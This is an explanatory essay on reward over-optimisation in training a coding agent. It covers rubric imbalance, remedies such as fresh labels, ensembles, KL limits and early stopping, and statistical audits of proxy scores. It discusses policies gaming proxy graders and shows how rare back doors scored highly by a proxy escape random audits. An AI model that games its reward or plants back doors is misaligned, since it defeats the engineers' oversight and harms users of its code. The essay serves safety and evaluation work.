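A better grader didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric left things out. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the original model with the policy trained using the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had become 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise.

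About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance may explain the result, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that by changing the weights, and they ran each version only once. An engineer who writes a rubric for code will probably have the same difficulty, because she can list the tests a change should include but not every way it could do damage.

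### What the remedies cost in expert hours

Fresh labels on the current policy are the most direct remedy and the most expensive. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a refitted proxy, and α and β stay the same. The total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one round gives 1.36. A second round adds 0.94, and going from two rounds to four adds another 0.94. If each round needs 500 ten-minute labels, the second round takes 83 hours of labelling, and the third and fourth together take 167. The formula fails for very short rounds, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. It also assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last, which is doubtful if the faults that survive training are the ones engineers find hardest to see. Still, Ye and Benton's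 relabelling experiments and the Atari results support the general conclusion that fresh labels help.

An ensemble requires no extra labels. The developers fit several proxies to the same data and reward each action with the lowest of their scores. If three proxies give an insecure change 9, 8 and 3, it earns 3. Earlier studies reviewed by Aouad and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. Proxies fitted to the same labels will all miss a fault that the engineers missed. Different models can also share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Ibarz and colleagues tried using an ensemble to choose which clips to label, but picking the clips on which the models disagreed worked no better than picking at random.

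Developers can also limit drift by subtracting a multiple of the KL from the reward. This takes no expert time either, apart from the labels needed to choose the limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They noted this could depend on the training settings.

A KL limit is a poor defence against rare harm. If back doors go from 0.1% to 1% of the agent's changes and nothing else shifts, the KL is

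0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

A limit of 7.4, the peak in the example above, would allow this tenfold increase and far larger ones.

Early stopping saves computing and expert time if the developers know when to stop. They can't judge this from the training reward, which under the weak grader was still rising at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose using the self-internalisation gap, which requires no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable it finds those answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it indicated a stopping time within 100 steps of the panel's.

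However, this signal detects only a failure to learn the rubric. The gap kept closing under the strong grader, even as judges without the rubric came to prefer the original model. The developers can only find out whether the engineers still approve of the agent's work by asking them.

### Auditing many scores with a few labels

Suppose the engineers label 200 random changes from the current policy, on a scale of 0 to 100, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is 20/√200 = 1.41 points. The developers can get a more precise estimate from the same labels, because they also have proxy scores for all 20,000 changes:

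estimate = mean proxy score on all actions + mean (expert score − proxy score) on the labelled actions.

If the proxy's scores average 74 on all the changes, and the engineers' scores average 6 points lower than the proxy's on the 200 they labelled, the estimate is 68. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It is correct on average however biased the proxy is, as long as the engineers label a random sample and the developers haven't fitted the proxy to those labels. Fitting it to them would make its errors smaller on the labelled changes than elsewhere.

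The precision now depends mostly on how much the proxy's errors vary. If they have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error falls to about 10/√200 = 0.71. Without the proxy, the engineers would need 800 labels to match this, which would take 133 hours at ten minutes each, so the proxy saves them 100 hours. The 20,000 changes are only a sample of what the policy might do, which raises the standard error slightly, to 0.72.

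The developers compare two audits to see whether the agent has got worse. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.72, or about 1 point, so a fall of 2 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The two audits take 67 hours. Without the proxy scores, the developers could reliably detect only falls of about 4 points or more from the same labels.

The proxy's errors will probably grow as the policy learns to exploit it. If their standard deviation rises from 10 to 20, the standard error returns to 1.41 and the proxy no longer makes the estimate more precise. The estimate is still correct on average, and the developers can tell from the growing gap between the engineers' scores and the proxy's that it is time to refit the proxy.

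Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of actions to send to the expert when both kinds of score cost money. Let V be the variance of the expert's scores, E the proxy's mean squared error, and c the cost of a proxy score divided by the cost of an expert label. The best share is

√(c × E / (V − E)),

provided that E is less than V/(1 + c). Otherwise the proxy isn't worth using. Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $200 an hour costs about $33. If a proxy score costs one cent, c is 0.0003. With V = 400 and E = 100, the share is √(0.0003 × 100/300), or 1%, which is 200 labels for 20,000 changes.

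The experts can also label more of the changes that the proxy is likely to get wrong. The best rule selects each change with probability proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1, and divides each correction by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this rule to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on questions from Chatbot Arena. They reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that expert labels alone required.

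The "expert" in that test was the majority of ten verdicts from another AI model, and the settings for the rule came from earlier comparisons between other models. The improvements were smaller when the researchers learned the settings from the first 200 labels instead. On a data set with human labels, combining the two kinds of score also helped, but choosing the uncertain cases was hardly better than choosing at random. For the five engineers, a random audit is simpler and works almost as well.

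All these estimates treat the engineer's label as the truth. If she misses a hole in her ten-minute review and the proxy misses it too, the correction is zero. The developers could treat her quick labels as a proxy for slow ones, choosing a few of the labelled changes at random for ten-hour reviews and adding the average difference between the slow and quick scores to the estimate. Twenty such reviews take 200 hours. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the sampling adds an uncertainty of about 2.2 points, so the reviews could reveal a large shared error but not a small one.

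### Why a good average can hide a disaster

Suppose 20 of the 20,000 changes contain a back door, and the proxy gives each of them 90 points when the correct score is 0. Together they lower the true average by 0.09 points, an eighth of the audit's standard error. The 200 labelled changes have an 82% chance of including none of them. By the 3/n rule, finding no back doors in 200 changes is still compatible with a rate of 1.5%, or 300 back doors in the full 20,000.

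Scoring in dollars instead of points would give the disasters their proper weight, but it would make the audit far less precise. If each back door costs $10 million, the average cost is $10,000 per change. Because almost every change costs nothing and a few cost millions, an average over 200 labels has a standard error of about $22,000, more than twice the average being measured.

Asking the proxy a yes-or-no question doesn't solve this. When one change in a thousand contains a back door, the variance of the correct answers is only about 0.001. Under the condition Angelopoulos and colleagues derive, the proxy then adds nothing to a random audit if it misjudges more than about one change in a thousand, which is the error rate of a proxy that never reports a back door.
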